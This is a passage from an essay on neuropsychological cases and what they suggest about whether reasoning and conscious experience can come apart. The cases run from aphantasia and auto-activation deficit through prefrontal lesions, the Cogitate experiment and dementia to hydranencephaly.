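*Spatial Transformation in Mental Rotation Tasks in Aphantasia* (Zhao, Della Sala and colleagues, 2022) tested M.X. on cube figures again several years later. He was right on 61% of trials, and 13 healthy controls were right on 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so everyone found this version hard, and M.X.'s normal accuracy does not show that he could do it well. His response times still did not rise steadily with the angle of rotation, and the link between the two was significantly weaker than in the controls. However, he took an average of 1.8 seconds longer when the figures were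 turned than when they were aligned.

The same researchers then gave him a task that made matching by eye much harder. They flashed a single letter (F, L, P or R) for half a second, upright or turned by up to 150°, and M.X. had to say whether it was normal or mirrored. Most people do this by mentally turning the letter upright. By then M.X. was 71, had an IQ of 136, and still gave the lowest possible answers on the imagery questionnaire. He and 11 men of similar age and intelligence each completed 960 trials.

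Zhao and colleagues also recorded EEG. From about 350 milliseconds after a rotated letter appears, the voltage over the parietal scalp usually becomes more negative, and the change is greater the further the letter is from upright. Researchers treat this signal as a marker of mental rotation.

| Measure | Normal letters: M.X. | Normal letters: controls | Mirror-reversed letters: M.X. | Mirror-reversed letters: controls |
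|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96.3% | 95.5% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Extra time when the letter was turned | 136 ms | 138 ms | 94 ms | 197 ms |
| Correlation between time and angle | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between brain signal and angle | −0.97 | −0.47 | 0.42 | −0.47 |

(The paper prints 0.96 for M.X.'s response times with both kinds of letter, but its other statistics for mirror-reversed letters imply 0.89.)

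This time M.X.'s response times rose with angle for both kinds of letter. His brain signal changed with angle in the usual way for normal letters but not for mirror-reversed ones, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that he had not consistently rotated the reversed letters as the controls did. Even upright letters, which needed no rotation, produced a voltage about three times as large as in the controls.

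The difference for mirror-reversed letters is less certain than it appears. The correlation of 0.42 comes from only five angles, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.95. The comparison with the controls gave a p-value of 0.036 on a one-tailed test, which would be about 0.07 on a two-tailed one. The signal is also an average over many trials. If M.X. began mentally rotating the mirror-reversed letters at a different moment each time, as Phillips suggests he might have, the average could hide a rotation on every trial.

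### What was M.X. turning?

M.X.'s skills reminded Della Sala of blindsight, and he and his colleagues called the condition "blind imagination". On this reading, M.X. still forms and uses images but does not experience them. He would be a striking case of access without experience, because he would use the images to solve a problem and not just to guess.

Phillips objects that unexperienced images should still have some of the effects that images normally have. He cites three experiments on people with aphantasia. Most people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine something bright, but those of people with aphantasia do not. Frightening stories make most people sweat, but people with aphantasia hardly respond to them, though they do respond to frightening pictures. And when someone sees a green pattern with one eye and a red pattern with the other, imagining one of the colours beforehand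 usually makes that pattern more likely to appear first, but not in people with aphantasia.

The participants' pupils widened when they had to imagine more objects, which suggests that they were making an effort, and those who read the stories could summarise them afterwards. This counts against the reply from defenders of unconscious images that the participants may not have tried to imagine anything. The experiments are good evidence against hidden images complete with colour and brightness, but they do not rule out a hidden representation of shape or position, which we would not expect to make pupils shrink. Most of the participants had lifelong aphantasia, so M.X. might differ from them.

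Zeman and his colleagues instead favoured the explanation that M.X. had switched strategies. There is good evidence for this on some tasks. He said he matched the cubes by eye, and his response times fit this. In another test, he had to remember positions in a grid. Repeating the word "the" aloud made him worse at this but tapping out a pattern did not, which is the reverse of what usually happens, so he may have been remembering the positions in words.

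A verbal strategy is less plausible for the letters, because describing a letter in words would not obviously take steadily longer the further the letter was turned, or produce the brain signal associated with rotation. Phillips also cites an experiment in which people who reported no mental imagery saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second and had to remember its tilt for nine seconds. They did as well as the controls, although the researchers had designed the task to make verbal strategies difficult.

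Phillips proposes that most people with aphantasia have lost, or never had, visual-object imagery but still have spatial imagery. Visual-object imagery is rich in colour, brightness and detail, as when someone pictures a sunset. Spatial imagery is a more schematic sense of where things are and how they are arranged, and may be no more like seeing than like touching. A person with only spatial imagery could mentally rotate a letter but would have nothing to report when asked how vivid their image of a sunset was.

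Brain damage can impair visual-object imagery and spatial imagery separately. In the 1980s Martha Farah and colleagues described a patient who was normal at mental rotation and at scanning an imagined map, but very poor at remembering colours or saying whether an animal has a long tail. Other patients show the opposite pattern. The standard imagery questionnaire covers only visual-object imagery. On another questionnaire that covers both kinds, people with aphantasia rate their spatial imagery at least as highly as other people do.

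However, some of these ratings may reflect skill more than experience. Someone who is good at mental rotation might agree with the item "I can easily imagine and mentally rotate 3-dimensional geometric figures" even if they experienced no image of a turning shape. Dean and Morris asked a better question by having volunteers rate how vivid their image of a particular rotating shape was. These vividness ratings were related to performance on rotation tasks, while scores on the standard questionnaire were not.

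M.X. probably used different methods for different tasks. Matching by eye explains his results with the cubes well, and spared spatial imagery best explains his results with the normal letters. It is unclear whether he experienced the letters turning. Zhao and colleagues report that he still could not form a mental image of what he had seen, but he might have said this even if he had a faint sense of something moving round. They argue against the idea that he had images without being aware of them, because the brain signal should then have been normal for both kinds of letter. This argument is weak because the result for mirror-reversed letters is so uncertain.

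Whichever explanation is right, M.X. still saw letters and faces, and he noticed the darkness when he closed his eyes. He could reason well after losing his visual images, which shows at most that reasoning does not require them.

### Minds that empty when left alone

Other patients, with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, report a much larger loss. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to start actions and have strong connections with the frontal lobes. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described the first case in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981). The patient, a man whose brain was damaged after a wasp sting, had what they called a "mental vacuum". In 1984 they described three patients with the same loss of drive. Laplane later named the condition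 auto-activation deficit.

*Empty mind* (Baars, 2002) summarises a review by Laplane and Bruno Dubois. One patient lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth, and when someone asked what he was doing, he said he was waiting for a light. Another stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower and started mowing as soon as his son told him to move. A businessman, apparently the man with the wasp sting, did almost nothing all day but could play high-level bridge when other people got him started. These patients say their minds are empty when they are left alone.

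Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old university professor whom he followed for more than seven years. Before he had small strokes in his basal ganglia, the professor used to start work at three in the morning. Afterward, he would sit silently in front of the neurologist until the neurologist spoke, and then answer briefly but sensibly. Whenever Habib asked what he had been thinking about, the professor said he had been thinking of nothing at all.

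His memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high. But he did very badly on the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the examiner says only "right" or "wrong" and the patient has to work out whether to sort the cards by colour, shape or number. After 50 trials he had not found the first rule. Discovering rules is central to reasoning, and S.A. and G.S. could do it despite having hardly any grammar, so this man's reasoning should not be called normal.

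L.D., a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose, had a similar profile. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues report in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (2019) that he scored 99 on Raven's matrices 15 months later (the average is 100). But on a card-sorting test he named only 2 rules correctly, while healthy people name about 14. Three years after the overdose, he was choosing films and going shopping unprompted, and he reported more mental activity. His matrices score was then 92, so his inner life had apparently become fuller without any improvement on these puzzles.

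### Why asking is a problem

L.D.'s mind may not have been empty during the puzzles, because the reported emptiness and the test scores come from different times. Patients say their minds are empty at times when nobody is asking them to do anything, but during a test an examiner is giving them tasks. *Drowning Mr. M*, a Scientific American article on the same condition, reports that patients pass intelligence tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. The businessman had other players and a hand of cards in front of him when he played bridge, so his mind may have been as full as theirs during the game and emptied when it was over.

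Asking about a mental state can also end it. Once the neurologist asks the professor what he is thinking, the professor has something to think about, so he can describe the emptiness only from memory. His report that there was nothing could mean that he had no experience at all, that he was looking at the desk and hearing the traffic without any thoughts about them, or that he had thoughts and forgot them. Forgetting seems less likely for the professor, whose memory was good, than for L.D., who could freely recall only 5 words from a list after a delay, compared with 14 for healthy people.

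The condition may also affect what patients report. L.D. mentioned his emptiness only when someone asked him directly. A person who lacks the drive to start mowing a lawn may also lack the drive to try to recall what he was just thinking, and may answer "nothing" because that is easiest.

Some details suggest that these patients' minds are not completely empty. Scientific American describes a patient who lay in bed and could not stop counting the ceiling tiles. It also describes a young woman whose parents left her in the shade on a beach. She stayed there as the sun moved round, and was badly burned. According to the article, she felt the heat. If that is accurate, she was having an unpleasant experience during the hours she did nothing. By "empty", the patients may mean a lack of thoughts, plans and wishes rather than a lack of experience.

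### Waking the patients from dreams

Studying dreams avoids part of this problem, because no one is talking to the patient during sleep. Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013), in *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, monitored 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 healthy people over two nights. The researchers woke participants during REM sleep, when people most often report vivid dreams, and asked what had been going through their minds.

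Four of the patients (31%) reported dreams, compared with 92% of the healthy group. Two of those four said that their minds were blank during the day. The patients' dreams were short and contained nothing bizarre or emotional. Leu-Semenescu and colleagues suggest that signals from the brainstem can produce simple dream images even in people who have no spontaneous thoughts while awake.

Being woken is also an interruption, but the dreams the patients described had begun before it. At least two people with a daytime blank were therefore able to have an unprompted experience, remember it briefly and make the effort to describe it. This makes it harder to dismiss all their reports of waking blankness as forgetting or lack of effort. The argument would be stronger if more than two patients had described dreams, and if memory for dreams worked in the same way as memory for passing thoughts. The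 nine patients who reported nothing may have had no dreams, or may have forgotten them.

### Blank moments in healthy people

Healthy people also sometimes say that they were thinking of nothing, which researchers call mind blanking. Some researchers use the term only for moments without any content, while others include moments when a person had thoughts but failed to notice or remember them.

In December 2025 Esteban Munoz-Musat and colleagues published an experiment that compared people's reports with their brain activity. According to the Paris Brain Institute's *Not Thinking About Anything* (2025), 62 volunteers did a long, tedious task while the researchers recorded EEG. During the moments that volunteers described as blank, distant parts of the brain were less closely connected. A later part of the brain's response to images on the screen, 250 to 300 milliseconds after they appeared,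 was also largely absent. On some theories, this is when a person becomes conscious of an image.

The recordings capture brain activity from before the volunteers gave their reports, so reporting cannot have caused the difference. The researchers suggest that a blank is a brief loss of consciousness in someone who is awake, and they estimate that blanks take up 5% to 20% of waking hours. Their interpretation is plausible but not established. The missing response indicates lost experience only if the theories that link it to consciousness are correct, and people who are just drowsy or inattentive might also show a weaker response.

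Even if the researchers are right, blank moments are poor evidence that people can reason without experience, because the volunteers were slower and made more mistakes during those moments. A person might keep pressing a button for a second or two with nothing in mind, but nobody has shown that someone in that state could work out a new rule.

Similar recordings from patients with auto-activation deficit, made while they sat alone, could help show whether their emptiness resembles these blanks. But any resemblance would be limited to a state in which the patients do very little. To find a dissociation between reasoning and experience, researchers would have to find the same signs while a patient was solving a problem.

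### Control without the feeling of effort

The feeling of mental effort occurs during difficult thinking, so studying a patient who has lost it avoids the same timing problem. *Effortless control* (Naccache, Dehaene and colleagues, 2005) describes R.M.B., a patient with damage to the inner surface of the left frontal lobe, including part of the anterior cingulate cortex. R.M.B. did the Stroop task, in which a person sees a word such as "red" printed in green and has to name the colour of the ink. Most people have to hold back the urge to read the word. This takes executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking and override habits.

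Healthy people said they felt more effort when the task demanded more control, and their skin conductance, a measure of slight sweating, also rose. R.M.B. resisted the urge to read as well as they did, but reported no feeling of effort and showed no such rise in skin conductance.

The skin measurements are useful because they do not depend on what R.M.B. was willing to say. If R.M.B. had felt the effort but set a high bar for reporting it, the sweating should still have occurred. But if the feeling of effort is partly a feeling of the body's own arousal, the lack of arousal may also explain the loss of that feeling.

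Some of R.M.B.'s thinking was impaired. In a gambling game, the patient chose badly between packs of cards with different long-term risks, as other people with damage in this region do. Bodily reactions may therefore help with some decisions even if they are unnecessary for naming the colour of a word. R.M.B. lacked only the feeling of effort, and could still see the words and their colours throughout and say that the task did not feel like work.

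Even taken together, these cases do not show that a person could lose every kind of experience and still reason. M.X. reasoned without visual images, R.M.B. kept control without a feeling of effort, and the professor could sit for long periods without thoughts, but each patient may have relied on what was left. M.X., for example, seems to have used words and a sense of space when he could no longer use pictures. None of these patients reasoned with no experience at all, and their reports give no reason to think that they could have.

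## Frontal-lobe damage and dementia: experience when reasoning declines

M.X. and R.M.B. lost particular kinds of experience but could still reason. Some people with frontal-lobe damage or dementia can no longer plan a meal or follow an argument, but may still have experiences. While they can still talk, researchers can ask them what they see and feel.

The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, supports planning, short-term memory and self-control. Some theorists believe that conscious experience also depends on it. If they are right, severe damage there should take away both reasoning and experience.

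### Operations on the frontal lobes

The most famous case is a man known as A., whose surgeon removed most or all of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. The neurologist Richard Brickner described him in 1936 and 1952. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) recount in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front* that A. once toured a neurological institute with a group that included two distinguished neurologists, and that nobody noticed anything unusual about him for more than an hour.

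A. had in fact lost a great deal. *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness* (2013), a review of such cases by the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch, describes him as childlike in intelligence and behaviour, and extremely boastful. But tests of his vision found nothing wrong, and Brickner's book quotes him at length without any remark that the world looked different. A. comes close to what we are looking for, a person with much less reasoning ability who still reports ordinary experiences. However, "childlike" does not measure how much reasoning ability he had lost, and he could evidently keep up a conversation.

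K.M., whom Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield described in 1940, had a similar operation to treat epilepsy. Boly and colleagues call the removal nearly complete, yet his IQ rose afterwards, perhaps because he had fewer seizures. That makes him a poor example of experience without reasoning, although IQ tests can miss the effects of frontal damage. Kozuch notes that people with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes often score normally or better but still act impulsively and without thought for the future.

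Penfield also operated on his own sister. She was one of two patients he and a colleague described who had prefrontal cortex removed from one side of the brain. Both afterwards had trouble with tasks that take several steps, such as preparing a meal, and complained that their thinking was disorganised. Neither mentioned any change in what they saw, and Penfield was well placed to notice if his sister had mentioned one.

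### Patient R.

A viral infection destroyed much of the brain of a man known as R in 1980. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues estimate in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (2012) that he lost about 90% of his insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals from inside the body, and about 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex. The infection also destroyed the inner surface of his prefrontal cortex on the right and badly damaged it on the left. Various researchers had proposed each of these areas as essential to self-awareness.

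R. can form hardly any new memories. While pretending to wipe R.'s nose, a researcher smeared it with black eye shadow. Fifteen minutes later R. looked in a mirror, wiped off the mark and said, "I wonder how that got there?" On two consecutive days he sorted 32 photographs without error by whether he was in them. When the researchers cropped the photographs to show only the face, he recognised himself in only 8 of 16. In another test he moved a box around a screen while the computer sometimes took over, and he rated how much control he had much as healthy people did.

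R. could recognise himself in a mirror, which is not the same as having experiences, but he also spoke about what he experienced. He laughed when the experimenter tickled his feet, and said it was "not as much" when he tickled them himself. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, report that emotional awareness of pain can also survive the loss of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala.

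R.'s intelligence is normal, so his case does not show that reasoning and experience can be separated. It counts against the idea that self-awareness requires the insula or the anterior cingulate. It is much weaker evidence about the prefrontal cortex as a whole, because the infection spared its outer surface on the left, including the dorsolateral area that theorists most often connect with experience.

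R. also insists that he can smell, although he cannot, which shows that a patient who can still talk is not always a reliable witness. Blindfolded, he sniffed a lemon and smelled nothing. When the researchers took the blindfold off, he said he could smell it, and explained that "sight makes things easier". Philippi and colleagues compare this to Anton syndrome, and here too it is unclear whether he imagined the smell vividly or only believed that he smelled it.

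### Does experience need the prefrontal cortex?

On global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning, memory and report. This availability is close to what Block calls access, and the theory implies that access and experience always go together. On higher-order theories, a person experiences red only if the brain also represents that he or she is seeing red. Supporters of both views usually give the prefrontal cortex a central role.

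Boly and colleagues hold that frontal cortex is needed for intelligent behaviour but not for experience. Besides A. and K.M., they cite a young man who fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes. He later married, brought up two children and had a professional life, and he never complained about his perception. Damage at the back of the cortex can remove the perception of colour or the ability to recognise faces. Patients often report flashes, touches or movement when surgeons electrically stimulate the back of the cortex, but much less often when they stimulate the front.

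In their figures for people with head injuries, 98% of those still vegetative after a year had damage to the rear of the corpus callosum, which connects the back parts of the two hemispheres. About half of vegetative patients had frontal injuries early on, but these did not predict who would recover. This is weaker evidence about experience than it seems, because "vegetative" describes behaviour, and about one in five such patients can follow commands in a scanner. Damage so deep in the brain may also just be a sign of a very violent injury.

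Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied in a companion article, partly on anatomical grounds. As Kozuch (2023) explains in *A Legion of Lesions*, they think A.'s surgeon removed most of his prefrontal cortex, while Boly and colleagues think the surgeon removed all of it. They also argue that after damage to one side, the rest of the network can reorganise to compensate. The case of Penfield's sister would then prove little, since she still had the other side.

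Their remaining objection is that the old tests were too coarse, and finer tests do show an effect. In one experiment, researchers showed people a target and then quickly covered it with a second image. Patients with prefrontal damage needed about 20 milliseconds longer between the two images before they reported seeing the target. Michel, in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, adds that the damage affected how visible they said the target was more than how well they identified it. The patients may have experienced less, or they may have become more cautious about saying that they saw something, the same ambiguity as in G.Y.'s case.

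### The gaps that nobody reports

Kozuch accepts that these small deficits exist but thinks they are not the kind a higher-order theory would predict if the prefrontal cortex produced the representations that make vision conscious. In that case, damage there should leave some of what the eyes take in without such a representation, and the patient should not experience it. Colour might vanish from one part of the scene and movement from another. Prefrontal neurons do not specialise in one place or feature as visual neurons do, so Kozuch expects the gaps to be scattered and to shift. Patients would surely mention this, yet he finds none who do.

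His best evidence is a 1949 study of 23 psychiatric patients in whom surgeons had removed parts of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. Robert Heath and colleagues tested the patients' eyesight with letter charts, checked their colour vision, and looked for blind spots by showing them small white objects against a black screen. They found no visual loss in any patient.

How much can 23 people show? If a share *p* of such operations caused a loss that the tests could detect, the chance of finding no losses would be

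(1 − *p*)²³

which falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 12%. So the study makes it unlikely that more than about one operation in eight caused such a loss. But only three of the patients had lost the dorsolateral area, the favourite of higher-order theorists, and for three people the limit is about 63%. A theory on which that area produces most of our visual experience would predict a loss nearly every time, so even this loose limit is awkward for it.

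This is a problem only if the tests could have detected a loss of visual experience. Someone with intact visual processing but no visual experience, like Block's imaginary superblindsight patient, might still read the letters. Kozuch replies that such people would be astonished at their own performance and would say so.

Higher-order theorists can also say that other brain areas took over from the damaged ones. Kozuch doubts this, and Makin and Krakauer doubt such takeovers in the cortex generally. The study that Odegaard and colleagues rely on found more activity on the undamaged side when patients got an answer right, but it had no healthy volunteers for comparison, so it could not show that the patients had recovered fully. An experiment on two monkeys partly supports both views. After damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex, their problems with memory and with detecting objects cleared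 up within three months. When the researchers then damaged the other side, the problems were worse and had not gone away six months later. Cases of one-sided damage are therefore poor evidence against prefrontal theories, but takeover is a less convincing explanation for A. and for Heath's patients, because surgeons had operated on both sides of their brains.

More fundamentally, Michel objects that on both kinds of theory, the mechanisms that produce experience are also necessary for reporting it. A patient who says "I see red" has therefore shown that enough of the mechanism survived, wherever the surgeon cut. He adds that damage that destroyed the whole prefrontal cortex would kill most people, and few of the survivors could take a test. Those who could might not notice what they had lost. Across studies, 19% to 88% of people who had gone blind in half the visual field were unaware of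 it.

Kozuch answers that most people notice this kind of blindness sooner or later, and that damage rarely destroys an ability completely. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral area in volunteers, the volunteers became worse at judging their own accuracy and more likely to say they had not seen a shape. They could still make reports, including reports that something was missing. A patient with partial damage should be able to do the same.

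Michel is right that a normal report cannot refute a theory on which reports and experiences share a mechanism. But this point helps the theory only if the patient's experience is also normal or nearly normal. If someone can lose large parts of the prefrontal cortex on both sides and still have nearly normal experience, then experience doesn't depend on most of what those parts do, including much of planning and self-control. That would separate experience from a good deal of reasoning, even if some small surviving piece of prefrontal cortex is essential to experience.

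The most severely affected patients can't describe their experience at the time because they stop talking. Knight described one person with very large damage on both sides who barely responded to anything. Damage around the anterior cingulate can cause akinetic mutism, in which people are awake and follow the examiner with their eyes but do not speak or obey commands. Some remember nothing of it. One woman who recovered said she had been able to follow conversations but had "nothing to say", and that her mind had been "empty". Her account resembles those of patients with auto-activation deficit and has the same weakness, since she gave it from memory.

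### The Cogitate experiment

Researchers have also looked for the role of the prefrontal cortex in people without this kind of damage. In the largest attempt, the Cogitate Consortium tested workspace theory against integrated information theory, which ties experience to how the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. According to *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, supporters of integrated information theory expect the brain basis of experience to be mainly at the back of the cortex. Both camps agreed in advance on what would count as failure. The consortium published the results in 2025 in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

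The 256 participants looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brain activity, in some cases with electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, because the viewer's experience changes both times. Only the first burst occurred. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how to test such theories, points out that equipment failure doesn't explain the missing burst, because other areas responded clearly when the picture vanished. Integrated information theory also failed a test, because areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised while the picture was visible, as the theory had predicted they would.

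To someone who agrees with Boly and colleagues, the missing burst suggests that the prefrontal cortex reacts to new things that may need a response and does not track experience. Supporters of workspace theory, who have published their own reading of the data, could reply that people hardly notice a picture vanishing when nothing depends on it, so there was little new experience to broadcast. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls the predictions of both theories peripheral because they depend on many extra assumptions about what an experience should look like in a brain recording. A theorist can give up one of these assumptions and keep the theory.

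The result also counts against higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what we see, but not against those in which that content is held further back in the brain and the prefrontal cortex only makes it conscious.

Recordings of this kind cannot show whether experience *needs* the prefrontal cortex. A second burst might have been a consequence of the experience, and its absence does not show what would happen if the area were gone. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes experiments on monkeys and mice in which researchers will interfere with the prefrontal cortex and see whether they can still read what the animal is looking at from areas further back. This would test where the information is, but not whether the animal experiences it. A mouse cannot report whether it sees a stimulus,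 and blindsight shows that a brain can hold information about a stimulus that the subject denies seeing.

### Feelings that outlast the memory of their cause

Dementia impairs reasoning more broadly than most frontal-lobe surgery does. Because the decline is gradual, researchers can ask patients the same kinds of question for years and see when they can no longer answer.

The best-known experiment is about memory. In *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease* (2014), Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez, Justin Feinstein and Daniel Tranel showed sad and happy film clips to 17 people with probable Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of similar age and education. The clips ran for about 20 minutes, and a memory test followed five minutes later, according to PsyBlog's *What Alzheimer's Patients Feel After Their Memories Have Vanished*. The patients remembered little or nothing, but they reported feeling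 sad or happy up to 30 minutes after the clips. Those who remembered less felt the emotion for longer, according to Alzheimer's News Today's *Alzheimer's Disease Patients Retain Emotions After Memory Loss*. Guzmán-Vélez said in an interview with Maine Public (2014) that sadness lasted longer than happiness.

Forgetting makes these reports more convincing in one respect, because someone who cannot remember a sad film has less reason than a healthy viewer to say "sad" just because it seems the right answer. The patients also did not need to remember the film to answer, since they were asked how they felt at that moment. It is not clear why forgetting should prolong a feeling, but perhaps people who remember the film can tell themselves that it was only a film.

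But these patients had not lost the ability to reason. Denmark's national dementia centre, Videnscenter for Demens, classes ten of them as having very mild dementia and seven as having mild dementia in its summary, *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*. The experiment separates feeling from memory of its cause, but it provides little evidence about advanced disease.

Other researchers have found emotional changes. Satler, Uribe and colleagues (2010), in *Emotion Processing for Arousal and Neutral Content in Alzheimer's Disease*, showed 14 patients and 10 healthy people a neutral story and an emotional one. The healthy group rated the two stories very differently, while the patients' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.32). With only 14 patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Rating a story also requires following it, so the patients may have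 felt less because they did not understand why parts of it were sad, even if they were still just as capable of sadness.

Frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal and temporal lobes, affects people's knowledge of themselves. *Executive Dysfunction and Reduced Self-Awareness in Patients With Neurological Disorders* describes a study of 67 patients in which unawareness of difficulties with everyday tasks was associated with shrinkage of the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex. Someone who wrongly insists that he can manage his own money has a false belief about his abilities, but he may still have experiences such as enjoying his lunch.

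### When the words run out

At first, a person with dementia can say "I'm sad" and explain why. Later she may say that she is sad but not why, and later still she may only nod when asked if she is sad. *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias* reports that patients' ratings of their own daily emotions stay reliable (consistent) and valid (measuring what they should) even in later stages, when patients may not remember what caused the emotions. Researchers normally check validity against other signs of emotion, such as what carers observe, so the check depends on how accurate those signs are.

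*Happiness, positive emotions, and subjective well-being in dementia* argues that people with moderate and even severe dementia still have positive emotions, partly on the evidence that film clips, photographs and music can evoke them. It also quotes an objection that we cannot call people happy or unhappy if they are unable to form an overall judgment of their lives. On that definition, happiness requires reasoning, so severe dementia would end it automatically. But people can enjoy a song without judging their lives as a whole.

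Eventually the only evidence of what a patient feels is her face, voice and behaviour. She may hold her husband's gaze, cry out when a nurse moves her leg, or become agitated when the people around her are agitated. Researchers can no longer ask her whether she means anything by these reactions, or how strong a feeling must be before she shows it. It is still easier to believe that she feels something than that a vegetative patient does, because her reactions often depend on who is there and what they are doing, which is not true of a simple reflex.

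Outward expression can overstate or understate what a patient feels. Some people with neurological damage burst into tears but say they are not sad, and a person who can no longer speak could not correct the mistake. Overlooking real distress may be more common. Han, Zaytseva and colleagues (2014), in *Impairment of Vocal Expression of Negative Emotions in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease*, found that the disease impairs the expression of negative emotions in the voice, so a patient could be in distress without sounding like it. A measure such as the PCI does not require the patient to express anything, but a high score would not distinguish distress from contentment.

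Relatives and nurses sometimes describe a person who, after months without speaking sensibly, suddenly talked clearly for an hour, often not long before death. Researchers call this unexpected or paradoxical lucidity. Much of the evidence is witnesses' recollections, so it is hard to know how often it happens or how clear the person really was. A well-recorded case would still be valuable, because someone could ask the person what the preceding months had been like. But the answer would depend on a badly damaged memory. Also, if the person could reason again for an hour, the disease had blocked that ability rather than destroyed it, so we could not be sure that it had been absent during those months.

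Without such an episode, the best guide to what a silent patient feels is how she behaved when she could still describe it. For example, a daughter may recognise the face her mother used to make when she said her hip hurt. Nobody can make that comparison for someone who never learned to speak.

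## Children born without most of the cortex, and living cortex cut off from the body

Children with hydranencephaly are born with fluid in place of most of the cerebral cortex, including nearly all of the frontal and parietal areas that other people use to solve new problems. They hardly ever learn to talk, so nobody can compare a child's expression with her earlier descriptions of her feelings. These children are the clearest example of experience without reasoning if they have experiences, and otherwise they show how much a human being can do without any experience.

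### What is missing and what is left

Hydranencephaly occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 births, according to *Unveiling what is absent within*, a case report on anaesthesia. The most commonly described cause is a blockage of both internal carotid arteries before birth, which cuts off blood to the cerebral hemispheres. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* reports that the researcher Myers produced the condition in monkeys by tying off the carotid arteries and jugular veins of fetuses, which he then returned to the womb.

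The brainstem, cerebellum and thalamus usually survive, but the amount of surviving cortex varies widely. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, writes that some cortex often remains at the back of the brain near the midline, on the underside of the temporal lobes, and in a strip that can reach into the frontal lobes. This tissue may be scarred or disconnected from the thalamus, so cortex visible on a scan may not work.

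A newborn with hydranencephaly can look healthy. *Hydranencephaly*, another case report, notes that such babies usually move their arms and legs normally and can suck and swallow. Stiff or floppy muscles, seizures and poor vision become obvious later. Doctors often tell parents to expect death within weeks or months, but Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, tracked the survival of 357 people and found that only a small, roughly constant share died at each age. The oldest was 35. But they found these people through a parents' support group, which parents whose baby dies in the first few days have little reason to join. The figures are good evidence that long survival is possible, but they probably overstate how common it is.

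### Visiting the children at home

In 1994 an American task force gave hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state, without citing evidence. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues challenged this in 1999. They visited four children with little or no cortex at their homes, examined them, and judged all four to be conscious. The children could tell familiar people from strangers, preferred some music to other music, and learned simple associations. In their title, they called the diagnosis of vegetative state a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If carers believe a child can't be aware of anything, they may give her too little attention for her to learn to respond.

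In 2003 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker joined an online support group for parents of children born without most of the cortex, and he read more than 26,000 of their emails. The next year he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and filmed four hours of video. The children smiled and laughed, and they cried and arched their backs when upset. A familiar adult could build up a game until a child went from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used a switch to turn on a favourite toy.

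Using a switch is more impressive than crying because babies aren't born with a reflex for it. The child must have learned that a movement has a certain effect. Still, Merker cites an experiment in which rats learned to avoid something unpleasant after surgeons removed their entire telencephalon, which includes the cortex. This kind of learning evidently doesn't need a cortex, but we still don't know whether it needs conscious experience.

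### How the midbrain might produce experience

Merker's theory starts from a problem that every moving animal faces. The animal has to decide where to direct itself, what to do there and which of its needs to satisfy, and these decisions depend on each other. For example, a hungry animal should approach food unless a predator is close enough to attack.

Merker proposes that the upper brainstem brings the three kinds of information together. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, maps the directions of things the animal could turn towards. The substantia nigra carries signals from the basal ganglia about possible actions. The periaqueductal grey supplies information about pain, fear and bodily needs. All three connect in the deeper layers of the colliculus. There, he suggests, the brain places a map of the body inside a map of the world, both centred on a single point of view.

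Merker then claims that this arrangement is enough to make any brain conscious, because our own experience is organised in the same way. Each of us seems to look out from somewhere inside the body at a stable world. In his view, the cortex greatly enriches this experience but doesn't create it. He suggests that vision in the midbrain alone might consist of "mere loci of motion in an otherwise featureless noise field".

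He also draws on the work of Wilder Penfield, who talked to patients under local anaesthetic while he removed large pieces of their cortex. They never lost consciousness. A person can therefore lose many different parts of the cortex without becoming unconscious, but each of these patients still had plenty of cortex left. Adults who suffer massive damage to the cortex on both sides usually end up in a vegetative state. Merker attributes this to their brainstems having come to depend on signals from the cortex, which the brainstem of a child with hydranencephaly never received.

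If he is right, these children do not fit the usual logic of a dissociation, in which an injury removes something from a normal system. They could show that a human brain that develops without most of its cortex can support experience. Ordinary adult experience might still depend on the cortex, as Merker largely accepts.

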